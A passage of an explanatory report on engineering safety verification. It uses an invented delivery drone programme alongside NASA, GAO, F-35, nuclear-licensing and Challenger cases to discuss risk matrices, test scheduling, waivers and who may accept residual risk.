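The practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) defended risk matrices, writing that they prompt robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and keep a risk workshop on track. In another article, he replied that critics who study a poorly defined matrix without its inputs do not capture how people use one. This is a fair defence of a matrix as an aid to discussion, but it does not support spending a test budget strictly in order of rating.

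Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's objection on real data for 12 infections that blood transfusions could transmit in Canada. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox had warned about. The matrix still separated the Low risks from the Medium ones correctly, although the Low group covered a thousandfold range. They found misrankings only after adding four invented hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. The test was limited because the real data included no risks in the top two levels.

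A more basic problem is that people may score the same hazard differently. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard that lists "significant variation between raters" among the method's limitations. Wall reports research in which people attached very different meanings to words for probability and treated chances below about 5% as zero. Most serious accidents have probabilities in that range.

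Scorers may also have a motive to rate risks lower. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the matrix may, consciously or not, lean towards estimates that attract less attention from managers. Krisper notes that in the car industry, moving a borderline hazard down one safety class can halve the development effort. The drone company could reduce this temptation by having its engineers estimate probabilities before they see which matrix cell their estimates fall in.

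### Gaps that share a cause or a mitigation

A matrix rates hazards one at a time, so the ranking depends on how an analyst divides them up. Without a working parachute, the drone's loss of power is a High risk at 1 in 500. An analyst could instead list four equally likely causes separately, such as failures of the motor controller, wiring, battery and connectors. Each would be rated Serious at 1 in 2,000, so four Serious entries would replace one High entry even though the drone was no safer. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting".

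The USAF notes that several non-compliances may belong to one hazard. Ranking open requirements individually can split that hazard's risk across several entries, so the company should group its gaps by hazard before it ranks them.

Requirements can also depend on each other. A burning battery stops supplying power, and flames that escape from the casing could destroy the parachute. Suppose the casing doesn't work and the flames always destroy the parachute. One drone in 500 would then fall without a parachute, and one in 50 of those falls would kill someone. That would add 1 in 25,000 to R1's target of 1 in 50,000, making the total three times the target, even if the parachute had passed every test when tested alone.

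Several hazards may also rely on the same mitigation. If the company counts on the parachute after power cuts, motor failures, bird strikes and lost radio links, one defective batch of parachutes would make all four hazards worse at once. To see the combined effect, the company can list every hazard that relies on the parachute and score each one as if there were no parachute.

Shared effects also make it harder to choose what to fix. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) showed that working down a priority list until the money runs out may not give the greatest benefit when the risk reductions are uncertain and correlated. Suppose the company can afford two of the measures on its list, which are, in order, a better parachute, a backup parachute and a stronger casing. If the better parachute works, the backup adds little, so the company might save more lives with one parachute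 and the casing. To find out, it would have to compare combinations of measures.

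## Scheduling tests before a commitment

A ranking shows which gaps matter most, but the deadline for closing each one depends on what the programme is about to commit to. If the drone company finds a flaw in its parachute before ordering 1,000 of them, it has to change the design, but if it has already built the fleet, it has to refit 1,000 drones.

### Counting back from the commitment

Engineers set a test date by working backwards from the commitment point, subtracting the time for each step that has to come first. The table shows this calculation for R1, using invented durations. The commitment is the parachute order for the first fleet, which comes well before the release review listed in the register as R1's deadline.

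| Step | Time needed | Latest start (weeks before the order) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read the evidence | 2 weeks | 2 |
| Redesign, second test and analysis, in case the first test fails | 10 weeks | 12 |
| Analysis of the first test | 2 weeks | 14 |
| Test flights | 3 weeks | 17 |
| Building test drones and fitting instruments | 6 weeks | 23 |
| Booking the test range | 12 weeks' notice before the first flight | 29 |

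The company can build the test drones while it waits for the range. The flights take only three weeks, but the company has to book the range 29 weeks before the order.

The ten weeks for a redesign are the easiest to cut, because the parachute will probably pass. Without them, the company could book the range 19 weeks before the order. But if the parachute failed, the company would have to delay the order or buy parachutes it knew were faulty.

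Some tests can't be hurried. GAO's *NASA* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office's annual assessment of the agency's major projects, describes electric thrusters NASA is developing that must pass a 3.5-year life test. To finish by the project's October 2028 milestone, a continuous test would have had to start by April 2025. Contract changes, a lapse in government funding and hardware that did not meet its requirements delayed the start, and the project now expects to miss the milestone. Officials hope to recover some of the time by moving the thrusters to a different spacecraft, where they would run for fewer hours and so need a shorter test.

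### Burn-down charts

Once the tests have dates, managers often track progress on a burn-down chart, which plots the actual and planned numbers of open verifications over time. NASA similarly tracks, for its reviews, how quickly projects close action items and reviewers' comments.

Say the drone company has 60 verifications to finish in 30 weeks. After 20 weeks it has closed 48, against a plan of 40. If it continued to close 2.4 a week, it would finish in week 25, five weeks early.

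That forecast is wrong if the company has closed the easy items first. Engineers naturally do this because they can inspect a label or check a calculation without waiting for a test range. If each of the 48 closed items took one person-week and each of the remaining 12 needs five, the company has done 48 of 108 person-weeks of work, or 44%, although the chart shows 80% of items closed. At the same rate of work, it will finish in week 45, which is 15 weeks late.

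NASA defines a "leading indicator" as a measure that helps managers foresee a problem in time to act, and its rules for spaceflight projects put more emphasis on such indicators at reviews (NASA, 2021). A simple count of open items is a poor leading indicator when the items differ so much in remaining work and risk. Weighting each item by the work it still needs would correct the forecast, and tracking items with High or Serious risks separately would show whether they are being closed.

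The line can also fall without new evidence, when a requirement is waived or deleted, so the chart should distinguish these cases from successful tests. The line should rise when a design change reopens a finished verification. R3 belongs on a separate list because no test in the schedule can close it.

### What an early test saves

Testing everything before every commitment would be slow and expensive. A simple formula gives a first estimate of whether an early test is worth its cost:

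Expected net saving = chance of a flaw × (late repair cost − early repair cost) − test cost

Without the early test, the company pays for a late repair if there is a flaw. With it, the company always pays for the test, plus an early repair if there is a flaw. The formula is the difference between these two costs. It assumes that the test will find any flaw, and that the flaw would otherwise be found later.

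The figures below are invented. For R1, the early test takes place before the parachute order. For R2, it consists of burning batteries in a few specially made thin-walled casings before ordering the mould.

| | R1 (parachute) | R2 (battery casing) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Late repair cost | $3 million | $4 million |
| Early repair cost | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |
| Test cost | $0.1 million | $0.3 million |
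| Expected net saving | $0.46 million | −$0.125 million |
| Chance of a flaw at which the test breaks even | 3.6% | 8.6% |

For R1, 0.2 × ($3 million − $0.2 million) is $0.56 million, which leaves a gain of $0.46 million after the test cost. For R2, 0.05 × ($4 million − $0.5 million) is $0.175 million, which is $0.125 million less than the cost of the test.

The last row is useful because the chance of a flaw is usually a guess. Testing R1 would still save money if the company had overestimated its chance of a flaw fivefold. The result for R2 is much less certain. With only one fire in the wrong casing as evidence, the company can hardly tell a 5% chance of a flaw from a 9% chance, and at 9% the test would save money.

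Tests also miss flaws. If a flaw makes the parachute fail once in ten openings, a series of 20 openings has an 88% chance of exposing it. Multiplying the chance of a flaw by 0.88 reduces R1's expected saving to about $0.39 million. The test's cost also includes any delay it causes.

The calculation for R2 has a more serious gap, because it leaves out harm to people. A casing flaw that "comes to light later" may be discovered when a drone burns on somebody's roof. The test would break even if the harm done before the flaw was discovered added $2.5 million to the late cost, since 5% of $2.5 million equals the $0.125 million shortfall. At an illustrative $10 million per death, that is 0.25 expected deaths. Using the earlier risk-scoring probabilities, a useless casing would cause 0.038 extra expected deaths over the life of a fleet of 1,000 drones, well below that threshold. In a fleet of 10,000,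 the total would reach 0.25 about two-thirds of the way through the drones' lives.

Many people would object to putting a price on a death to make this decision. The company can partly avoid the problem by treating buying the mould and flying the drones over people as separate commitments. Only money is at stake when it buys the mould, so the formula helps it decide whether to test first. Even if it buys the mould before testing, it still needs to burn batteries in the moulded casings before the drones fly over people.

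### Technology readiness levels

The formula uses the chance of failure, but there may be no sensible estimate of that for new technology. Many programmes use a cruder guide, the technology readiness level, which describes how realistic the successful tests have been so far. The table condenses the definitions in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

| Level | What engineers have achieved |
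|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic scientific principles |
| 2 | Worked out a possible application |
| 3 | Confirmed the key functions by analysis and laboratory studies of separate elements |
| 4 | Made the basic components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Tested the components with fairly realistic supporting parts in a simulated environment |
| 6 | Tested a representative model or prototype in a relevant environment |
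| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype at or near the planned design in real operating conditions |
| 8 | Proved the finished system in tests under expected conditions |
| 9 | Used the finished system successfully on real missions |

Level 6 requires both a realistic test article and realistic test conditions. The company's fire test had neither, and would count as about level 4. To reach level 6, the company would need to test a thin-walled casing on a representative drone, with air moving past it.

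Programmes commonly expect level 6 by the preliminary design review because of the commitments that follow. NASA wants technology development complete by about that point, just before senior officials set a project's cost and schedule. If a technology is still immature, those figures depend on a guess about how long it will take to develop. After the review, engineers also start to design everything else around the technology. If the drone's battery later needs a heavier casing, they may have to change the frame, the motors and the parachute.

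In GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2024), nine of the 11 projects that reported critical technologies had brought them to level 6 by this review. For weapons, GAO calls a technology mature only at level 7, though it accepts level 6 for satellites because realistic tests in space are difficult.

*Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes GAO's finding that moving up a single level can take several years, and that progress gets harder as a technology approaches maturity. A programme at level 5 a few months before its preliminary review may therefore be much further behind than it appears.

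Reaching a readiness level also does not verify a safety requirement. The drone could reach level 7 by delivering parcels in real streets without its battery ever catching fire. The technology would then count as mature, but R2 would be as uncertain as before.

### Programmes that commit too early

GAO's 2026 assessment covers 104 of the US Department of Defense's most expensive weapon programmes. Its clearest evidence on immature technology comes from programmes on a fast-track route, which aims to produce a working prototype, or a system ready for use, within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route (45%) started with immature technologies, some only at level 3 or 4. The technologies remained immature in seven of the eight programmes that GAO counted as still on the route.

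Since 2018, 11 programmes had started without identifying their critical technologies, meaning the ones they depended on. The Army identified the XM30 combat vehicle's critical technologies seven years after putting the vehicle on the fast track, and found that several were immature.

GAO contrasts these programmes with the F-15EX fighter, which started with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The comparison suggests that starting with mature technologies helps, but the F-15EX was also an easier project because it is a new version of an aircraft that has flown since the 1970s. GAO's figures show that early commitment is common and often precedes delay, but not how much of the delay the programmes would have avoided by waiting. The Department of Defense nevertheless agreed with GAO's recommendation that fast-track programmes should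 start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately.

Programmes also commit before they have finished the design. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Navy took up contract options worth more than $3.4 billion for six frigates before completing the ship's basic and functional design. In November 2025, the Navy announced that it would stop work on four of them, and the other two are under review. The Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two versions that did not meet soldiers' needs, and most will go into storage.

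GAO recommends following leading companies, which reassess the case for a product at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have validated the design. Its research covered 14 firms, which it chose partly for their record of success. Unsuccessful firms may have followed the same practices, so the research is better evidence that staged spending is workable than that it causes success.

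### Building the F-35 while testing it

Programmes sometimes deliberately overlap production with development and testing, which engineers call concurrency. The F-35 fighter is the best-known case. In March 2006, the year production began, GAO warned that the Department of Defense planned to build 424 aircraft by 2013, at a cost of more than $49 billion. Initial operational testing was not due to finish until 2013.

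The department later cut its early orders but kept buying aircraft before testing was complete. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012) found that the department still planned to buy 365 aircraft for $69 billion before developmental flight tests ended. In 2022, the programme was buying up to 152 aircraft a year with operational testing still incomplete. GAO warned that each additional aircraft increased the risk of expensive refits (Defense One, 2022). The department approved full-rate production in March 2024, 18 years after production began (GAO, 2024).

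By then the estimated cost of acquiring the aircraft had risen from $233 billion in 2001 to $485 billion. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) names a lack of knowledge and high levels of concurrency as the main causes of the programme's cost growth and delays. Correcting aircraft already built directly accounted for far less. The Department of Defense put the cost of concurrency at nearly $2 billion in April 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Modernization Program At Risk of Repeating F-35 Acquisition Mistakes, GAO Says*. Inside Defense reported a department estimate of $1.76 billion for refitting early aircraft. Either figure is less than 1% of the increase. Refit costs exclude delays and aircraft that cannot yet do their full job, but concurrency alone is unlikely to explain most of the growth.

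The programme repeated this pattern when it upgraded the aircraft's computers and software. Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, mainly because of development problems with the upgrade. In testimony to Congress, the head of the F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) called concurrency the "most critical challenge" of the wider modernisation effort.

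The programme has delivered more than 1,100 aircraft, though, and a military that refused to buy any before 2024 would have had to keep flying older ones. The useful question is how many units to build before the evidence arrives, because each one adds to the late repair cost. If refitting a parachute costs $3,000 per drone, the late repair cost for R1 is $3 million at 1,000 drones but only $0.3 million at 100. With the other figures unchanged, the early test pays for itself if the flaw would otherwise surface after more than about 230 drones had been built. A company that couldn't test in time could limit its first order to 100 parachutes, provided that the drones did not fly over people until it had run the test.

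### Boehm's evidence-based milestones

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, defined project milestones to account for missing evidence. He objected to holding reviews just because the scheduled date had arrived or the design documents were ready. A complete set of drawings describes what the company intends to build but may contain little evidence that the product will work.

*The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model* (2014) requires developers to bring evidence of feasibility to each milestone. They must show that a system built to the proposed design would meet its requirements, stay within the budget and schedule, and satisfy the people who depend on it. The evidence may come from prototypes, simulations, analysis or experience with similar systems. Developers plan and budget for this work as they would for any other product, and independent experts examine the results.

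Under Boehm's rule, any shortfall in the evidence is an uncertainty that the project must treat as a risk and plan for. The amount of evidence should also depend on the risk, so a project need not spend heavily to prove something that would be cheap to correct later. This leaves room for judgement, and a team eager to proceed can underestimate a risk as easily as it can overstate a test result, which is one reason to use independent experts.

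For R2, the company would enter the missing fire test in its plan for the mould order as a risk of 0.05 × $4 million, or $0.2 million, plus the possible harm to people. It could then look for ways to make a flaw cheaper to correct. A toolmaker can thicken a moulded wall by cutting steel away from the mould, but thinning it means adding steel, which is much harder. The company could therefore order a mould for the thin walls with enough spare steel to cut away, and burn batteries in the first casings from it. If this reduced the late repair cost to $1 million, the financial risk would fall to $0.05 million, and the company would have realistic casings for the test it needs before any drone flies over people.

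## Deciding at a review what may stay open

With a ranking and a test schedule, the drone company knows which gaps matter most and when to expect evidence. A review board must then decide whether the programme may make its next commitment while some requirements remain open. NASA's success criteria show how the answer can change as a project nears flight.

### NASA's success criteria

NASA describes the criteria as recommended best practices and expects each project to adapt them. A project that uses them unchanged should justify that choice. The table summarizes the criteria for missing and provisional values (TBDs and TBRs) and for other unfinished work.

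| Review | TBDs and TBRs | Other evidence and open work |
|---|---|---|
| Mission concept, system requirements and system definition | Identified, with acceptable plans and schedules | Main risks identified, with workable ways to reduce them |
| Preliminary design | Same | Design expected to meet the requirements at acceptable risk |
| Critical design | Same | Design expected to meet the requirements with adequate margins; verification plans complete |
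| Production readiness (usually for more than three units) | Same | High confidence that the production version will meet the requirements |
| System integration | Same | Earlier test results good enough to start joining the parts |
| Test readiness | Same | Test plans approved; project leaders accept the remaining risk where required |
| System acceptance | Resolved | Required tests and analyses complete, with satisfactory results |
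| Operational readiness | Resolved | All waivers and anomalies closed |
| Flight readiness | Resolved | Open items and waivers examined, and their residual risk judged acceptable |

At the two design reviews, the board mostly judges predictions, but by system acceptance it should have results. Similarly, up to system integration, a project may arrive with reviewers' old comments unresolved if it has a timely plan for closing them, but by system acceptance it should have closed them all.

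The rule on missing values probably becomes stricter at acceptance because the customer then compares the finished product with agreed criteria. Settling a value after delivery could also lead to an expensive refit.

A board also cannot judge how serious a shortfall is if the requirement has no agreed value. This helps explain why a spacecraft may fly with open items but not with TBDs. If R1 allows two seconds and the parachute takes 2.1, the board can estimate how much danger the extra tenth of a second adds and decide whether to accept it.

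The criteria on waivers are harder to reconcile, because all waivers should be closed at operational readiness, yet the flight readiness board may accept some. "Closed" may mean that the right people have approved the waiver, even though the system still falls short of the requirement. A project should agree on the meaning before the review, because reviewers could otherwise mistake a list of "closed" waivers for a list of solved problems.

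NASA also offers an optional design certification review, ideally held between the critical design and system acceptance reviews. By then, someone must have approved any waiver or nonconformance that affected the test hardware or test conditions. At such a review, the drone company would have to defend using a thick prototype casing in the fire test for R2.

### When a plan counts as enough

For most of a project's life, a project can pass a review with a missing value if it has an "acceptable" plan for it. The criteria do not define "acceptable", so a team under pressure can satisfy them with a plan that has no budget, or one that schedules the test after the commitment that the test should inform. The team can also postpone the date at every review and never produce a result.

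Some plans still look reasonable after they have become impossible to carry out. For example, NASA could not finish the full life test of its electric thrusters on time once the latest start date had passed.

A board can also approve plans that are each reasonable but unlikely to all finish on time. If ten items each have an independent 90% chance of closing on time, the chance that all ten do is about 35%. A single late supplier or test range could delay several of them at once.

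Before accepting a plan, the board can ask who owns the work, whether it is funded, and whether the plan leaves time for a repair before the commitment. It should also ask what the programme will do if the test fails. If the team would go ahead regardless, the plan gives the board no protection. Counting how often each date has moved also helps, because a third postponement is better evidence about the plan than its latest date.

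### The possible decisions

A board has more choices than stopping the programme or letting it continue. It can also combine them.

| Decision | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the commitment until the evidence arrives | The commitment is hard to undo and the evidence could change it | The delay costs more than the risk it avoids |
| Proceed with a dated condition | The evidence will arrive before anyone could be hurt | The date passes and nothing happens |
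| Restrict operation | The danger depends on where, when or how people use the system | Users exceed the limits, or managers relax them without new evidence |
| Add a mitigation | Another safeguard can cover the gap | The new safeguard is itself unverified |
| Waive the requirement | The shortfall is known and its risk is tolerable in this case | Later teams treat the waiver as proof of safety |
| Change the requirement | The requirement is wrong or nobody can check it | The new wording suits the product rather than the people at risk |

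A dated condition works best when it blocks a particular event, because someone can move a deadline for fire tests from June to September with one email. A condition such as "No flights over houses until the fire tests pass" still applies however late the tests are, provided that someone has the power to ground the drones.

Restrictions let a team gather evidence while limiting the harm that a failure could do. Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes*, described how a German research project did this with four driverless vehicles. The project had five release stages:

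1. People drove the vehicles on test sites at up to about 5 km/h.
2. People drove them on test sites without that speed limit.
3. The vehicles drove themselves in a controlled environment, with safety drivers ready to take over.
4. The team rehearsed the public demonstration without guests.
5. The vehicles gave the demonstration on a test track.

The team agreed early on which documents each stage would need. A committee then judged the remaining risk before allowing the next stage. Loba and colleagues found it hard to decide how much evidence to require. Asking for too much at an early stage delayed the tests that would have produced more evidence, while asking for too little made the release meaningless. An outside certification agency also recommended for or against each release, but Loba and colleagues warned against releasing a vehicle on that recommendation alone. They wanted the committee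 itself to study the documents, which ran to about 700 pages per vehicle for the final stage.

The project reached its public demonstration in May 2023, with passengers in three of the vehicles. This shows that the stages were workable for one research team on a test track. It is weak evidence that the stages prevented accidents, because there was no comparison with a team that worked differently.

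The project was also strict about new mitigations. It was developing a function to bring a vehicle to a safe halt, but because the function was still experimental, the team gave it no credit in the safety argument and treated it as something that might malfunction and cause an accident. The team relied partly on people beside the track who could stop a vehicle by radio, which was simpler to check. The drone company should treat an untested backup parachute like the experimental function, since the parachute might open in normal flight.

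A waiver is appropriate when the system is known not to meet a requirement. Before a requirement comes under formal change control, NASA calls the same permission a "deviation". Under NASA's December 2024 directive on spaceflight projects, the organisation that set the requirement normally decides on the request, after consulting the others that helped to set it, which keeps a team from excusing itself. The team must also tell the next level of management about the request. If a requirement does not apply, as with a rule about crew seats on an uncrewed probe, a designated official can rule it "non-applicable" without a waiver.

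A waiver leaves the requirement in force for everyone else but does not remove the danger. NASA waived a rule on backup seals in the space shuttle's booster joints before one of those joints failed and destroyed Challenger in 1986. Changing the requirement affects everyone it covers, so the board should first ask whether the new version would still have seemed right if the test had gone well.

### Writing down the reasons

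NASA requires a waiver request to include a rationale, an evaluation of the risk and references to all the supporting material, and the decision is kept in the project's records. A board needs much the same record when it lets an unverified requirement stay open, because the people who later rely on the decision may not have attended the review.

A sound rationale covers the following points:

- the requirement, what is missing, and the hardware and software versions the evidence comes from;
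- the risk if the unproven mitigation works and if it does not;
- the alternatives the board considered and why it rejected them;
- the exact commitment the decision allows, with any limits on use;
- the evidence still due, its owner, and what happens if it is late or unfavourable;
- the person who accepted the risk, and any objections.

A reader of the rationale "The risk is low and testing will continue" cannot tell which risk the board meant or what result would have changed its decision. A useful rationale lets readers notice when it is no longer true. For example, if the board accepted a drone's battery casing because the drone would fly only over fields, a sales manager who wants to serve a suburb should be able to see that the approval does not cover that use.

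### Who may accept the risk

The US military's standard, MIL-STD-882E, leaves it to department policy to determine who may accept a risk, as AcqNotes' *Accept risk and document* shows. Under Department of Defense Instruction 5000.88, issued in 2020, the programme manager may accept Low and Medium risks. A Serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a High risk goes to the component acquisition executive, the senior buying official of a service such as the Army. The department announced in November 2025 that portfolio acquisition executives would replace programme executive officers.

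Higher risks go to more senior officials for acceptance, partly because a programme manager has a stake in the decision. A delay counts against the manager's own schedule, while an accident may happen years later, when someone else is in charge. A more senior official can also find money for another test, or decide that the military can do without the system for a while. Having to explain a High risk to that official gives the team a reason to reduce it first.

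The senior officials who accept higher risks know less about the hardware than the project team and may see only a short summary. Teams can also avoid senior review by scoring a risk one level lower, a temptation that already exists with risk matrices. An independent check on the score therefore matters as much as the seniority of the person who signs.

Under the standard, a "user representative", an organisation chosen to speak for the forces that will operate the system, also takes part throughout the system's life and must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. Its members know how crews will really use the equipment, and those crews will face much of the danger. According to AcqNotes, the government must keep the records supporting each risk acceptance, including the system's configuration, for as long as the system exists.

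The NASA directive goes further on consent. When a decision involves risk to human safety, the people who will take the risk, or their official spokespeople and managers, must formally consent to it. The responsible manager must then accept the risk, and the safety organisation must agree that it is acceptable.

Astronauts and test pilots can consent to the risk, but people under a delivery drone cannot. They may not know that it is overhead, and they gain nothing from a delivery to someone else. An aviation regulator can act for them to some extent, and the company could consult residents. Neither amounts to the consent of each person at risk, so reviewers have a reason to ask for stronger evidence than a volunteer crew might accept.

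### Independent engineers and formal dissent

NASA separates the people who run a project from those who check its engineering and safety. The checkers, called technical authorities, cover engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. Their authority comes from the agency's administrator through a chain of written delegations. The project does not fund them, and their own centre signs their performance appraisals. The relevant technical authorities must formally agree, on the technical merits, to decisions about residual risk to safety or mission success.

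Their independence has limits. The project manager has a say in appointing the project's engineering authority and remains responsible for the project's safety. If the two disagree, the manager may "proceed at risk" while more senior officials settle the dispute, as long as the next level up on both sides knows. This is reasonable when the work is easy to undo. But a dispute about a launch may not be settled until after the launch, so a company copying this rule should exclude any step that could injure someone.

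In May, NASA (2026) made its associate administrator chief engineer as well, a change the agency said would protect the autonomy of critical engineering decisions. Under the 2024 directive, the associate administrator chaired the council that oversees NASA's largest projects. If that is still so, the same person oversees a project's progress and leads the engineers who are supposed to check it independently. In the same reorganisation, though, the directorates that run the projects began reporting directly to the administrator, which keeps them out of the chief engineer's chain of command.

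NASA gives any team member three choices about a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and dissent formally. A formal dissent goes to at least two levels of management above the original decision. If there is time, both sides write a joint paper with the facts they agree on, their positions, the likely effects and their recommendations. In an emergency, they can present the same material orally and write it down afterwards. Management must give the dissenter a written decision, which the dissenter can appeal as far as the NASA administrator. Since 2021, the director of a NASA centre has also been able to request faster escalation.

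The joint paper is probably the most useful part for a smaller organisation. Two engineers who disagree about whether to fly may find that they accept the same test results and differ only on how much risk is tolerable, which is a question for a manager. Or they may disagree about what a test measured, which another test could settle. But the process works only if people are willing to use it. An engineer who expects to lose a promotion may choose to "disagree but fully support", and the board will then mistakenly believe that the engineers agree.

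### Acceptance criteria in a nuclear licence

NASA can adapt its own criteria, but the owner of a new US nuclear reactor may face legally binding ones. Under Part 52 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, a company can obtain a combined licence to build and operate a reactor. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses with their acceptance criteria, together called ITAAC in the industry. The company may not load fuel until the commission finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria.

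In February 2012, the commission issued the combined licence for Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia. Southern Nuclear, the plant's operator, reported in late July 2022 that it had completed all 398 ITAAC for the unit. The commission made its finding on 3 August, and workers began loading fuel in October. The reactor entered commercial operation on 31 July 2023.

If some ITAAC are unfinished 225 days before the scheduled fuel loading, the regulations require the company to explain how it will complete them. The explanation helps the commission and the public prepare, but it cannot substitute for completing them. The company cannot relax a criterion by itself, because changing one requires the commission to amend the licence.

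Setting the criteria early means nobody has to decide what counts as proof while a finished plant sits idle and interest builds up on its loans. But it requires engineers to know years ahead which checks will matter. That is easier for a reactor with an approved standard design, like Vogtle's, than for a new kind of drone. A poorly chosen criterion could also hold up a safe plant until the commission amended the licence.

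Even when the list is complete, some questions stay open because some tests need a fuelled reactor. During start-up testing at Unit 3, engineers found vibrating pipes in the cooling system and had to correct the problem before the reactor could start. Southern's parent company disclosed the vibration in January 2023, five months after the commission's finding.

### The drone company's decisions

At its critical design review, the drone company has to decide about R1 (the parachute) and R2 (the battery casing). R3 (the limit on injuries) stays in the register until the chief engineer brings a proposal to the release review.

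For R1, the board lets the design go forward but holds the parachute order until the parachute has opened on time in 20 power cuts in a row. That series would probably expose a common flaw before the company has a fleet to refit. The board also restricts the drones to empty land and allows flights over people only after the final parachute has succeeded 300 times in a row, which is roughly what the company's 99-in-100 claim requires. The first 20 successes count toward the 300 if the design has not changed. If one opening fails for no identifiable reason, the company would need about 470 trials with no second failure to support the same claim.

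For R2, the board approves the casing mould on condition that the toolmaker leaves the spare steel needed to thicken the walls later. The company will then burn batteries in the first moulded casings. Its risk estimate assumed that the casing would prevent 95% of deaths from battery fires, so the board asks for evidence that it contains at least 95% of fires. At 95% confidence, that takes 59 contained fires in a row. The rationale might read:

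> The company will order the mould with R2 unverified. The only evidence is one fire, in still air, in a prototype casing with thicker walls. The battery engineer puts the chance of a flaw at 5% and the cost of correcting it at up to $1 million. Testing specially made casings first would cost $0.3 million, more than the expected repair cost of $0.05 million. This decision covers the mould only. No drone may fly over people or houses until 59 batteries in a row have burned in moulded casings, in moving air, without flames escaping. If a casing fails, the toolmaker will thicken the walls and the count will start again. The head of safety agrees. One engineer objects that the 5% estimate is based on little evidence.

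The programme manager can approve the mould, because only money is at stake, and test flights over empty land, where the event risk is at most Medium. For deliveries, both risks would still be Serious even if every test succeeds, so someone above the programme manager would have to accept them at the release review, with advice from a head of safety whose salary is not paid from the drone's budget.

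## Four crewed spaceflights approved with a safety question open

NASA's flight readiness criteria allow a spacecraft to fly with open items if the board judges the residual risk acceptable. Between 1986 and 2026, managers approved four crewed launches even though a critical part had already behaved in a way its designers had not expected. Two of the crews died, one came home in a different spacecraft, and one returned safely in its own.

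### Challenger's booster seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Each joint had two rubber rings, called O-rings, to hold in the gas. The second was a backup, but nobody had shown that it would seal if the first failed.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, traced the doubt to a test in 1977. Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected pressure to push the metal parts of the joint together, but they moved apart. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Thiokol did not think the movement mattered much. Marshall and Thiokol still disagreed about the size of the movement when Challenger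 flew.

In its list of critical items, NASA wrote in 1980 that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the pressure had passed 40% of its expected maximum, but it still classed the joint as having a backup. Marshall withdrew that classification in December 1982. The joint now broke a shuttle rule that a system must survive a single failure, so NASA waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the backup would work in all but rare cases.

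By then hot gas had begun to damage the rings in flight. After a shuttle returned with two eroded rings in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, and managers accepted the damage on that narrow margin. On a flight in April 1985, the first ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the gas then eroded the second ring.

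Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded by imposing a "launch constraint", which blocks further flights until somebody resolves a problem or justifies flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Engineers had concluded that the leak check before launch used too little pressure to reveal a bad ring, so they doubled it. But the check also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As the test pressure rose in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems rose from 12% to 88%.

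In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problems, although its engineers were still looking for a solution, and on 23 January 1986 Marshall's tracking system showed them as closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error and said it had kept the constraint out of Challenger's readiness review. The entry cannot fully explain the omission, because the top-level review took place eight days earlier, on 15 January. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the senior officials above Marshall in the launch decision, had never heard of the constraint or its waivers, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level.

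A correct record might not have stopped the launch. The constraint concerned nozzle joints, but Challenger's leak was in a "field joint" between two booster segments. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned the company in July 1985 that the same failure could happen in a field joint and kill a crew.

The night before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. They had found that cold rings sprang back into shape slowly. At 75°F a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion.

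Boisjoly testified to the Rogers Commission that a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Thiokol then recommended launching, over the objections of Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich that night but did not mention the dispute.

Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove its boosters were ready, but that evening felt it had to prove they would fail. It had too little data on cold joints to do that, so the lack of evidence counted in favour of launching when it should have counted against it.

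The flight records contained a warning. That night, managers compared only the flights with damaged rings and found damage at both warm and cool temperatures. The warning became visible when the commission also included the flights without damage.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage to field-joint rings |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

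If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.

### Columbia's foam

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from the external fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and broke open the heat protection on its left wing. Columbia disintegrated during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

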